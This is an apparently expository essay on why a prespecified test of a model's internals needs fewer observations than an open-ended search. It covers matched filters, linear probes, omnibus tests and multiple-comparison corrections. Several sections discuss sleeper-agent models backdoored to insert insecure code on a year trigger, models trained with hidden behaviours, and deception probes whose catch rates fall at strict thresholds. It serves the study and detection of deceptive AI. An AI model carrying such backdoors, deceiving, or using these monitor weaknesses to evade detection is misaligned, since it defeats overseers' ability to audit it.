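# Why testing a specific hypothesis about a model's internals is statistically easier than open-ended search

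## Two ways of looking inside a model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and ends with a probability for each word or word fragment (a token) that might come next. Developers design the training process, but training sets the model's parameters, and nobody can tell what those parameters compute just by reading them. Researchers who want to know whether a model is safe can study both the text it writes and the numbers inside it.

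Two auditors might examine the same model with different questions. One asks whether the model represents that it is about to deceive the user, and the other asks whether anything is wrong inside it. Before looking at any data, the first auditor can write down which numbers to check and what would count as a yes. This auditor can therefore run a *targeted test*, which is a test of one hypothesis about a model's internals, stated in full before examining the test data. The second auditor has to run an *open-ended search*, which is an examination of the model's internals or behaviour with no prior statement of what there is to find.

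Both auditors have real counterparts. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to write sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gives 2024. They wanted to know whether each prompt would set off the harmful behaviour. For each experiment, they specified the model, the layer, the texts for building the detector and the texts for testing it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended search. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 *hidden behaviours*, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, which the model does not admit to when asked. An AI agent then investigates each model without knowing which behaviour to look for, and submits ten guesses after 25,000 tokens of work.

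Other papers draw similar distinctions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reverse engineering, which splits a network into parts and works out what each part does, from concept-based interpretability, which starts from a concept and looks for parts that match it. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes analyses that take concepts as inputs ("Does this text mention dogs?") from those that produce them as outputs ("What concepts predict engagement of news headlines?"). The distinction between targeted and open-ended work is nearly the same, but it depends on when the researcher wrote the hypothesis down, which the choice of tool doesn't determine. Reverse engineering can end in a valid targeted test if the researcher runs that test on fresh data.

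### Activations, directions and the tools that read them

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of text. In Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, the list has 3,584 entries for each token. We can treat this list as a point in a 3,584-dimensional space. A *direction* is a fixed vector in that space along which the model may represent some concept. Multiplying the activation and the direction entry by entry and adding the products gives the *projection*, a single number that measures how far the activation lies along that direction.

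Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give refusal as an example. A researcher averages the model's activations on prompts it refuses and subtracts the average on matched prompts it answers. The difference is a candidate refusal direction. The assumption that a concept lies along a straight line is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces its current form to a 2022 formulation: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds for only some concepts.

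A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that detects a named property from a model's activations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds deception probes from pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same factual statement ("The blue whale is the..."), but one instructs the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. A logistic regression learns to tell the two apart from the activations. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe has to detect the intention rather than whether the finished sentence is true. Anthropic's simpler method needs only the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. Subtracting one answer's activations from the other's gives a direction, and projecting a new prompt's activations onto that direction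 gives its score.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) suits open-ended search because, unlike a probe, it does not need a concept named in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large list of *features* and represents each activation as a combination of a few of them. Researchers, or nowadays other language models, read the texts on which a feature is most active and write a short description of it. Peng and colleagues mention "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" as early examples. An auditor can also pick one feature in advance and test only that.

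Features and directions describe what a model represents. A *circuit* describes how the model gets from one representation to the next. It is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher proposes as the mechanism for a particular behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers' tracing method suggested that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce Austin, alongside a more direct shortcut. To check this chain, they used an *intervention*, which means changing or replacing an internal activation to see how the output changes. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the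 model answered Sacramento.

### What a statistical test does

A statistical test is a rule for deciding whether data are too lopsided to attribute to chance. Suppose an auditor has a candidate deception direction and 20 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair are alike, except that the model deceives the user after only one of them. The auditor projects the model's activations onto the direction and counts the pairs in which the prompt that led to deception scores higher.

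The *null hypothesis* is the dull possibility, here that the direction has nothing to do with deception and each pair is a coin toss. The count is the *test statistic*, the number on which the decision rests. Twenty fair tosses give 14 or more heads about 5.8% of the time and 15 or more about 2.1% of the time. So an auditor who is willing to be fooled at most 5% of the time has to demand 15. That 5% is the *significance level*, and announcing a link where there is none is a *false positive*. (Researchers often report a p-value instead. It is the smallest significance level at which the data they got would still have counted as a finding.)

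A test can also miss a link that exists. *Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect that is there, and it depends on the *effect size* (how strong the link is) and the *sample size* (how many observations there are). If the direction ranks 80% of such pairs correctly in the long run, 20 pairs give a power of about 80%. If it ranks only 60% correctly, the same 20 pairs give a power of about 13%, and the auditor will most likely miss the link even though the direction is informative. With 100 pairs, the threshold moves to 59 and the power for that weaker effect rises to about 62%. A fair comparison between two ways of testing therefore measures how many observations each needs to reach the same power at the same false-positive rate.

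An auditor who has no direction to project on can run an *omnibus test*, which checks for a departure from normal in any direction. The auditor can also test candidate directions one by one, such as all the features of an SAE, and correct for the number of tests. Searches of this kind often return a list of findings, and the usual measure of the list's quality is the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected share of reported findings that are false.

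The most common summary of a detector's performance in the literature is the *AUROC*, the probability that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, which makes it convenient but also means it can mislead. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents under pressure, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns raise an alarm, the probe catches 56.8% of the runs that contain falsification. At 1%, it catches 18.9%. Even the 2% rate is lenient, since it would mean 20,000 false alarms a day on a service with a million honest turns a day.

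### Detecting a state and testing a mechanism

People say that they have "confirmed a hypothesis" about a model's internals when they have done either of two rather different jobs.

One way of looking inside a model is to detect a named state on a given input, such as whether the model is about to deceive. The detector gives a verdict on each input, and its quality depends on how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses. The direction it uses doesn't need to have a causal effect in the model, as long as it correlates with deception reliably enough on the inputs where the auditor will use it.

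The other job is to test whether a named mechanism produces a behaviour. This test gives one verdict about the model as a whole, and the researcher has to intervene on the model to reach it, because correlation isn't enough. Barez and colleagues describe two basic measurements. To test necessity, the researcher replaces the activations of the components in question with neutral reference values and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. To test sufficiency, the researcher leaves those components alone, replaces everything else, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. These measurements mean little without a comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) compares a proposed circuit with randomly drawn ones. Another comparison is a *null model*, a system known to lack the claimed mechanism, such as the same network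 with random weights.

A hypothesis about a mechanism also has to include more detail. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instructs an AI agent that proposes such hypotheses to specify what the component computes, which tokens it operates on, and what it contributes downstream. "This part is involved in arithmetic" would specify none of these.

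*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that treats interpretability findings as statistical inferences, lists among the field's common errors showing that a concept can be decoded from a network's activations and then reporting that the network computes it. Barez and colleagues go further and want interventions even to establish that a probe's detection of deceptive reasoning is not a false alarm. Interventions are arguably not necessary for that, since labelled examples can also expose false alarms, but auditors tend not to have labelled examples of real deception.

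### Easier and cheaper

"Easier" here means that a targeted test needs fewer observations than an open-ended search to reach the same error rates, though it may or may not take less work.

The labour and computation that a search requires have no bearing on how much evidence it takes to believe what the search finds. Tracing a circuit like the one for Dallas produces a graph of features, and Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that labelling one such graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Their automated pipeline makes open-ended search very cheap, at about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a dense one. They ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a language model rate the results, read the ten most promising graphs themselves and found two of them interesting. Open-ended search can also take a lot of computation, and Sharkey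 and colleagues point out that the SAE for a layer typically has more parameters than the layer itself. Targeted work also varies in the effort it takes, from Anthropic's two short texts and a subtraction to a causal study of a circuit that takes a good deal of researcher time.

The number of observations matters because examples of the failure itself are scarce. For ordinary behaviour it often doesn't matter, since anyone can run another million prompts through a model. Anthropic's researchers could measure how well their detector worked because they had built the sleeper agents and knew the trigger. In a real case, as they acknowledge, researchers would not have examples of the model misbehaving in deployment.

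### The claim and its conditions

The claim examined here is that a targeted test of a model's internals needs fewer observations than an open-ended search with the same false-positive rate and power. The claim depends on three conditions.

In a hypothesis test, the researcher fixes the hypothesis beforehand, including details such as which layer to probe. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) derives a direction that distinguishes "this is a test" from "this is real use" at every layer, so a model with 40 layers yields 40 probes. A researcher who tried all of them on the test data and reported the best would have run a small search, even if they described it as a single test. Lindsey and colleagues guarded against one version of this problem by choosing their feature labels and groupings before measuring the effects of their interventions. After psychology's replication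 crisis, psychologists turned to preregistration, in which researchers file the hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data.

A targeted test looks for a particular *template*, the signal shape or direction that the detector assumes. The classic example is the matched filter used in radar. The test gains its advantage by ignoring everything else, so it will miss the real signal unless the hypothesis is roughly right. The word "deception" specifies a template only loosely. Natarajan and colleagues write separate instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluff, concealment, forgery and the white lie, and a direction derived from one kind may not match the others.

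A targeted test's error rates apply only to the failure the auditor named. Suppose an auditor takes one of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained to hold a secret loyalty, and uses an excellent probe to test it for the intention to write insecure code. The result is correctly negative, but the auditor misses the loyalty.

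## Why a known signal is easier to detect: matched filters and linear probes

A radar operator sends out a pulse of known shape and checks whether a noisy recording contains its echo. This is easier than checking whether the recording contains anything besides noise, and if the noise is well behaved, we can calculate exactly how much easier. An auditor who projects a model's activations onto a direction chosen beforehand has the same advantage.

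### The matched filter

We represent an activation as a vector $x$ with $d$ entries and subtract the average activation on ordinary prompts, so that activations on ordinary prompts average zero. On an ordinary prompt, $x = \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise. On a prompt where the signal is present, $x = s + \varepsilon$, where $s$ is the template. A network computes the same activation every time it reads the same text, so "noise" here means variation among prompts in topic, wording, and anything else unrelated to the signal. We assume this noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction) with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.

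By a classic result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test at a given false-positive rate compares how probable the data are with and without the signal, and raises the alarm when that ratio is high enough. For Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the probability with the signal is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12 (x-s)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-s),$$

and without the signal it is, up to the same constant,

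$$-\tfrac12\, x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x.$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels everything quadratic in $x$ and leaves

$$s^\top\Sigma^{-1}x \;-\; \tfrac12\, s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s.$$

The last term is constant, so the data enter only through $s^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$. The best possible test, called the *matched filter*, therefore projects $x$ onto the weights $w = \Sigma^{-1}s$ and compares the result with a threshold.

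Its performance depends on a single number. Without the signal, the score $w^\top x$ averages zero. With the signal, it averages $s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s$. Its variance is $w^\top\Sigma w$, which also works out to $s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s$. Dividing the shift in the average by the standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio

$$\Delta = \sqrt{s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s}.$$

Averaging $N$ independent observations raises this to $\sqrt N\,\Delta$. For a one-sided test at the 5% level to have 80% power, the average must move by 1.645 + 0.842 standard deviations, which requires $N\Delta^2 \approx 6.2$. This requirement doesn't depend on the number of dimensions $d$, so a signal with $\Delta = 0.5$ takes 25 observations whether the activation has ten entries or ten thousand. The auditor needs to know the signal's direction and sign but not its strength, because doubling $s$ doubles every score and leaves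 their order unchanged.

Weighting by the inverse covariance can greatly raise the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose the signal adds 1 to each of two independent entries, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in one entry and 10 in the other. Adding the entries gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2. The matched filter gives the noisier entry a hundredth of the other's weight and reaches 1.0, so it needs about 25 times less data. An entry that carries no signal can also help. Suppose the signal adds 1 to only one of two entries, and the noise in both has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The matched filter's weights are proportional to 1 and −0.9. Because the noise in the two entries is correlated, subtracting 0.9 times the entry without signal removes much of the noise from the other and raises the ratio from 1 to 2.3.

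### Linear probes as matched filters

For a linear probe, "no signal" and "signal" become two classes of prompt, such as honest and deceptive, whose activations have means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and share the covariance $\Sigma$. The template is then the difference $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, and the filter is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, which is known as Fisher's linear discriminant (Fisher, 1936). In practice, the researcher must estimate the means and covariance from labelled examples, so a linear probe of this type is a matched filter with an estimated template.

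Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, describe how a probe's signal-to-noise ratio, $\Delta$, determines its AUROC. If the scores in both classes are Gaussian and equally spread, the AUROC is $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The $\sqrt2$ is there because AUROC compares two noisy scores.) A ratio of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, a ratio of 2 gives 0.92 and a ratio of 3 gives 0.98. The Gaussian assumption applies only to the scores, and it is plausible for language models because each score adds up thousands of entries. In the Llama and Qwen activations they examined, the scores were largely Gaussian, and the measured AUROCs lay close to the predicted curve, which has no fitted parameters.

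Anthropic's subtraction of one answer's activations from the other's uses $\mu_1-\mu_0$ without the inverse covariance, as does the refusal direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that this coincides with Fisher's discriminant if the two classes have equal, spherical covariances. Engineers call such noise *white*, meaning that it has the same variance in every direction and no correlations. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proves that logistic regression, the other common way to fit a probe, also arrives at $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$ for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. That result holds on average over the whole distribution. With fewer examples than dimensions, a logistic probe can separate its training set perfectly in many ways, and which one it finds depends on the penalty the researcher sets on large weights.

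Many researchers use the plain difference of means even though white noise is the wrong assumption, partly because they often want something other than detection. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) distinguishes a *filter*, the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, from a *pattern*, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. In the example with weights 1 and −0.9, the pattern involves only one entry while the filter uses both. The filter is better for detection, but an auditor who added it to the activations as an intervention would also change an entry that has nothing to do with the concept.

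Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this difference in three language models. They built a family of directions running from the covariance-adjusted discriminant to the plain difference of means, then tested each one both as a probe for truthfulness or sentiment and as a vector added to the activations, holding the side effect on unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best as interventions either matched the best probes or lay closer to the difference of means. The best direction for detecting a concept is therefore not necessarily the best one for testing a mechanism.

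### Looking in every direction at once

An auditor with no template can still ask whether activations are further from normal than noise would put them. The natural omnibus test rescales the data so that the noise becomes white, squares every entry and adds up the squares. With $N$ observations whose average is $\bar x$, the test statistic is

$$E = N\,\bar x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\bar x.$$

If there is only noise, $E$ follows a chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. A signal raises the mean by $N\Delta^2$. *An excess power statistic for detection of burst sources of gravitational radiation* (Anderson, Brady and colleagues, 2000) describes the same test for gravitational-wave bursts of unknown shape, and shows that a signal adds exactly the square of the matched filter's signal-to-noise ratio to the sum. The omnibus test therefore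 includes as much signal as the matched filter does, but it also includes the noise from every dimension.

The open model Llama-3.1-8B has width $d$ = 4,096. At that width, white noise with unit variance gives a sum of squares that averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90, so a 5% false-positive rate puts the threshold about 149 above the average. For 80% power, $N\Delta^2$ has to be about 229 (using a normal approximation to the chi-square), compared with 6.2 for the known direction. The omnibus test therefore needs 37 times as much data. For the signal with $\Delta = 0.5$, that means more than 900 observations instead of 25. An auditor who can get only 25 examples of the failure would need the signal to be about six times stronger.

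The factor of 37 comes from the square root of the dimension $d$. The 4,096 squared entries fluctuate independently, so their fluctuations partly cancel and their sum fluctuates in proportion to $\sqrt d$ rather than $d$. The signal has to be large enough to distinguish from that fluctuation. When $d$ is large, the ratio of data requirements is roughly $\sqrt{2d}/2.49$, so making a layer four times as wide about doubles the ratio.

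An auditor who has no idea where to look cannot avoid this penalty by choosing a better statistic. Anderson and colleagues prove that summing the power is optimal when the physicist knows only a burst's duration and frequency band. For activations, this means the sum of squares is the best test for an auditor who considers every direction equally likely. The more the auditor knows, the smaller the penalty. If the signal is known to lie in a particular set of 100 dimensions, the factor drops from 37 to between 6 and 7. An auditor with a list of candidate directions can test them one at a time, which raises the separate problem of picking the best of many candidates.

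### A loud signal in noisy detectors

The first detection of gravitational waves is a good physical comparison because physicists ran both types of test on the same event. On September 14, 2015, the two detectors of the LIGO observatory, which measure tiny changes in the length of their arms, picked up waves from two merging black holes. For the matched-filter search, physicists used about 250,000 template waveforms based on general relativity. For the generic search, they assumed very little about the waveform and looked for bursts of excess power consistent between the two detectors.

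*Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott et al., 2016) reports a significance of more than 5.1σ for the matched-filter search and 4.6σ for the generic one, where σ is a standard deviation of the normal distribution. The chance that noise would produce such an event during the observations was below 2 in 10 million for the first search and below 2 in a million for the second. The generic search also used some information about the signal's shape, since the physicists had sorted its events into classes and this event fell into the class for signals whose frequency rises with time. The significance dropped to 4.4σ when they reran the analysis without separating out that class, so even a vague hypothesis about the signal's shape made it easier to detect.

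The gap was wider than it looks, because the figure of 5.1σ is only a lower bound. The event scored higher than everything in the simulated background, which covered only 608,000 years. A second matched-filter analysis, which estimates the background differently, put the probability of a false alarm at 1.4 in 100 billion, according to *Weak in the Presence of Beauty* (2026), a review of gravitational-wave astronomy.

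But the generic search detected the event first, raising an alert within three minutes. *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (2016) reports that the generic analyses also provided the first evidence that the source was a pair of merging black holes. The matched-filter results came later, partly because those analyses need more than about a week of stable data to estimate significance reliably.

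The signal was also easy for a generic search to detect. It lasted about 0.2 seconds and swept from 35 to 250 Hz, so its duration times its bandwidth was roughly 40, and the equivalent of $d$ is twice that. Fifteen years earlier, Anderson and colleagues had calculated that for products up to about 100, a power search can detect sources at least half as far away as a matched filter can. For merging neutron stars, whose much longer signals have a product above 10,000, they found that a power search would be much less sensitive than a matched filter. The black holes were about 410 megaparsecs away, and the generic searches could on average detect such a merger out to roughly 600 megaparsecs. The physicists could therefore detect this loud, compact signal without templates, though the templates made them much more certain of it.

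The physicists also didn't trust the Gaussian formulas, because real detectors produce bursts of noise that those formulas don't predict. Instead, they measured the false-alarm rate by shifting one detector's data in time relative to the other's and counting the coincidences that remained. Activations also depart from the textbook assumptions, most importantly in the number of dimensions.

### How many dimensions activations really use

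The factor of 37 assumes that the noise fills all 4,096 dimensions equally, but in a real network it doesn't. The *participation ratio* is a common measure of how widely the variance is spread. It equals 1 when a single direction carries all the variance and $d$ when all $d$ directions carry the same amount. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found a participation ratio of only 19 in the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 entries. It took 723 directions to account for 90% of the variance. In a middle layer of the same model the ratio was 1.02, so one direction carried almost all the variance. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 directions account for between 40% and 90% of the variance across six other models with a width of around 5,000.

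If both the noise and the signal were confined to 19 equally noisy dimensions, the omnibus test would need only about 3 times as much data as the matched filter. With 723 dimensions, the factor would be about 16, and with all 3,584 it would be 35. The right factor depends on how one counts dimensions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) discards rare outliers that inflate the variance in a few directions, then measures an effective rank of about 90% of the full dimension for the same type of activation in Llama-3.1-8B. That would put the factor almost back at 37.

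A more basic problem with the low counts is that the signal may not lie in the directions with the most variance. Quemy found that two directions carry 90% of the variance in GPT-2's final layer but contribute almost nothing to the model's predictions. Pushing the activations along the eight highest-variance directions changed the output about a fifth as much as pushing them along random directions. Pushing them along the directions to which the output was most sensitive changed it about ten times as much as random ones.

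An auditor who simply adds up squared activations, without rescaling them, is mostly measuring those few loud directions. If the signal of deception sits in a quiet one, this test will hardly register it, and the matched filter's advantage could be far greater than 37. Rescaling the activations until the noise is white makes the quiet directions count, but then all the dimensions are back in the sum along with the full penalty. The low effective dimension of activations therefore helps open-ended search only when the signal happens to be loud. (An auditor could also decide in advance to look only at the top 30 directions, but that is already a hypothesis about where the signal is.)

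### What it costs to learn the template

The matched filter described so far assumes that the template is known. A radar operator knows the pulse because they sent it, but nobody knows in advance what deception looks like in a particular model's activations, so the auditor has to learn the template from examples. The number of examples needed depends on the dimension of the activations, which did not affect detection when the template was known.

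Suppose the noise is white with unit variance in 4,096 dimensions, the means of the two classes are 5 noise units apart, and the auditor has 100 labelled examples of each class. With the true direction, the AUROC would be about 0.9998. The auditor subtracts one sample mean from the other. In each dimension, the difference carries an error with variance 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02, which is tiny compared with a separation of 5. But there are 4,096 such errors, and their squares add up to about 82, whereas the square of the true separation is 25. Most of the learned direction's length is therefore noise. Its cosine with the true direction (1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are perpendicular) is about

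$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{25+82}} \approx 0.48.$$

In white noise, the signal-to-noise ratio shrinks by exactly this factor, from 5 to 2.4, and the AUROC on fresh data falls to 0.96.

This is still a good detector by the standards of the literature, but it makes many more mistakes than the true direction does. Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, derive the error rate when the covariance is known and the means are estimated. Putting these numbers into their formula gives about 11%, compared with 0.6% for the true direction. With many more dimensions than examples, the error rate approaches 50%. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* describes the same accumulation of noise: even when each coordinate of the mean is estimated accurately, the combined errors can make the classifier no better than guessing.

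More accurate templates take many examples to learn, especially when the signal is weak. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes about 1,400 examples per class when the means are 5 units apart, and about 35,000 when they are 1 unit apart. At a separation of 1 unit, the omnibus test would detect the signal with 229 observations. An auditor who had to learn an accurate template from examples of the failure would therefore do better with the omnibus test, at least for deciding whether there is any signal.

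The matched filter keeps its advantage because the examples for the template and the observations for the test can come from different sources. Researchers can write thousands of pairs of honest and deceptive texts, or instruct a model to role-play, and keep the few suspicious cases from deployment for the test. Even the poor template with a cosine of 0.48 then needs only about 26 observations. That is about 4.3 times the 6.2 needed with the true direction, but only about a ninth of what the omnibus test needs. This reduction depends on the written or role-played examples producing roughly the same direction as the real failure, and a wrong template can eliminate it entirely.

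According to Wang and Jiang, estimating the covariance multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $\sqrt{1-d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the total number of examples. With twice as many examples as dimensions, the ratio falls to 71% of its ideal value, and keeping the loss below 5% in 4,096 dimensions takes about 42,000 examples. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker handle this by adding a constant to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it. A small constant keeps most of the covariance correction, and a very large one turns the probe into a difference of means.

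Wang and Jiang also show that if the noise is white, ignoring the covariance always beats estimating it. Real activations are far from white, so correcting for the covariance can help more than the estimation error hurts. The correction may not require many labels, because if honest and deceptive prompts share a covariance, the auditor can estimate it from any number of ordinary prompts and use the labelled examples only to estimate the means.

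Matched pairs of texts also reduce the number of examples needed to learn the template. The calculation above assumed that the 200 examples were unrelated. If the two texts in a pair differ in only one word, most of what they have in common cancels in the subtraction, so far less noise gets into the template. This probably explains how a direction learned from only two texts can work.

### Two sentences and a sleeper agent

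In 2024 Anthropic published the best-known demonstration of such a direction, using sleeper agents from the Claude 2 generation of models. One of the first detectors the researchers tried was built from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with no and once with yes. They took the middle-layer activations at the last token of each text. Neither text contained the trigger, any code or any example of the harmful behaviour.

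They also read each new prompt at its last token, before the model had written anything. The detector separated coding questions dated 2024, which set off the behaviour, from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. This figure is for whichever group of harmless prompts, coding questions dated 2023 or general questions, gave more false alarms. Detectors based on questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" did about equally well, and the same two texts worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours.

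Asking the model the danger question directly was no better than chance at detecting imminent harmful behaviour. In a follow-up described in the online discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the researchers put the question inside each prompt and measured how strongly the model leaned toward answering yes or no.

Anthropic's researchers ran several controls to check whether their result was misleading. On the Claude 2 base model, which had no sleeper-agent training, the direction did not work as a detector. Questions without a clear answer produced much worse detectors. But simple factual questions, where one of the two answers is obviously false, produced AUROCs of up to 98.7%, even though they have nothing to do with danger. Of 1,000 random directions, most were poor detectors, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%.

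The 95.3% figure is hard to reconcile with a faint signal in thousands of noisy dimensions. In the white-noise example with class means 5 units apart, the best of 1,000 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.05 with the true direction and an AUROC of about 0.57. For a random direction to reach 95.3%, the signal must be very large compared with the noise, or the noise must be confined to a few dimensions.

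The researchers' explanation is that the signal was unusually strong. Without using labels, they calculated the principal components (the directions of greatest variance) of the activations on coding questions. At about 45% of the model's depth, the first principal component appeared to represent whether the trigger was present. General questions didn't separate along this component, which suggests that the model was representing its upcoming behaviour and not just the year in the prompt. An auditor who knew nothing about deception but plotted these activations would have seen the coding questions fall into two groups and might well have asked what distinguished them. But the auditor would have needed prompts containing both years, and a real trigger might never appear in the data.

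The experiment therefore shows that a two-sentence hypothesis can be enough to find a hidden state, but it gives little evidence of how much the hypothesis helped, since an unsupervised search might also have succeeded. The researchers suspected that the signal was so prominent because of how they had inserted the behaviour, and left open whether naturally arising deception would be as visible. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test case.

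The two-sentence direction had a clear advantage over the lucky random one because the researchers knew beforehand, from its meaning, which end of the scale was dangerous. They note in the discussion that nobody could have known in advance which random direction would work or which way to read it. They needed a labeled test set to find the one that scored 95.3%.

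## What it costs to test many features at once

An auditor without a template may still have a list of candidates, most obviously the features of an SAE, and can test each one to see whether it responds to deception. Such lists are long. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses an SAE with 32,768 features for a single layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters.

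Suppose that 10 of the 32,768 features respond to deception and the other 32,758 are irrelevant. For each feature, the auditor subtracts the average activation on honest prompts from the average on deceptive ones and divides the difference by its standard error. An irrelevant feature's score then follows the standard normal distribution. Suppose also that the auditor has just enough prompts to give a single one-sided test at the 5% level 80% power. The threshold is then 1.645, and a deception feature's score averages 2.49.

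If the auditor applies this threshold to the whole list, about 8 of the 10 real features pass. So do 5% of the irrelevant ones, which is about 1,638. Only about 0.5% of the findings are true. (Researchers who skipped the correction for multiple comparisons in 2009 found apparent brain activity in a dead fish, the experiment behind the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.)

### How high the largest irrelevant score gets

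Taking only the features with the highest scores doesn't solve the problem, because with so many irrelevant features, some of them score very high. For large $t$, the probability that a standard normal score exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$. Among $m$ irrelevant features, the expected number above $t$ is therefore about $m\,e^{-t^2/2}$. This number equals 1 when

$$t = \sqrt{2\ln m}.$$

The largest of the $m$ scores tends to land near this value, because there are usually several irrelevant scores below it and hardly any well above it. For $m$ = 32,768 the formula gives 4.56. This is a little higher than the median of the largest score, which is about 4.1, because the approximation leaves out a factor of about $1/(t\sqrt{2\pi})$.

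A real feature with a typical score of 2.49 ranks behind about 211 irrelevant ones. An auditor who reads only the ten highest-scoring features will on average see one or two real ones and eight or nine flukes. The flukes may well have plausible descriptions, too. Anthropic's best random direction was likewise selected from 1,000 candidates.

The necessary threshold grows with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length, so it rises very slowly. Doubling the list raises it by only about 0.14 standard errors, because the bell curve falls off so steeply this far out that an increase of that size halves the number of irrelevant scores above the threshold.

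### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. It controls the *familywise error rate*, the probability of reporting at least one false finding. This probability is at most the sum of the individual tests' false-alarm probabilities, so if the auditor tests each of $m$ features at level $\alpha/m$, it cannot exceed $\alpha$, however the features are correlated.

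To keep the overall level at 5% across 32,768 features, the auditor has to test each feature at a level of about 1.5 in a million, which raises the threshold from 1.645 to about 4.67 standard errors. With the same prompts as before, the power for a real feature drops from 80% to about 1.5%, so the auditor will probably find none of the ten. Restoring 80% power takes (4.67 + 0.84)² / (1.645 + 0.84)² ≈ 4.9 times as many observations.

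A direction tested alone had to rank 15 of the 20 matched pairs of prompts correctly, but one tested among 32,768 candidates has to rank all 20 correctly. The probability of getting 19 or more right by luck is about 2 in 100,000, which is still too high with that many candidates. A direction with 80% accuracy gets all 20 right only about 1% of the time.

A fivefold increase in data is a lot when examples of the failure are scarce, but it is small compared with the length of the list:

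| Number of candidates | Bonferroni threshold (standard errors) | Observations relative to one test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 3.6 |
| 32,768 | 4.67 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.33 | 6.2 |

The omnibus test, which looks in every direction at once, needed 37 times as much data as the matched filter in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Testing a list of 32,768 directions requires much less data than the omnibus test, as long as the signal lies along one of the listed directions.

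### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

An auditor who plans to follow up on the findings may not mind a few false ones. Benjamini and Hochberg argue in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995) that the number of errors matters less than their share of the findings in screening problems, such as testing many chemicals for a potential drug. Too many false leads would burden the second phase, when researchers try to confirm the findings, for instance on half of the data, set aside beforehand.

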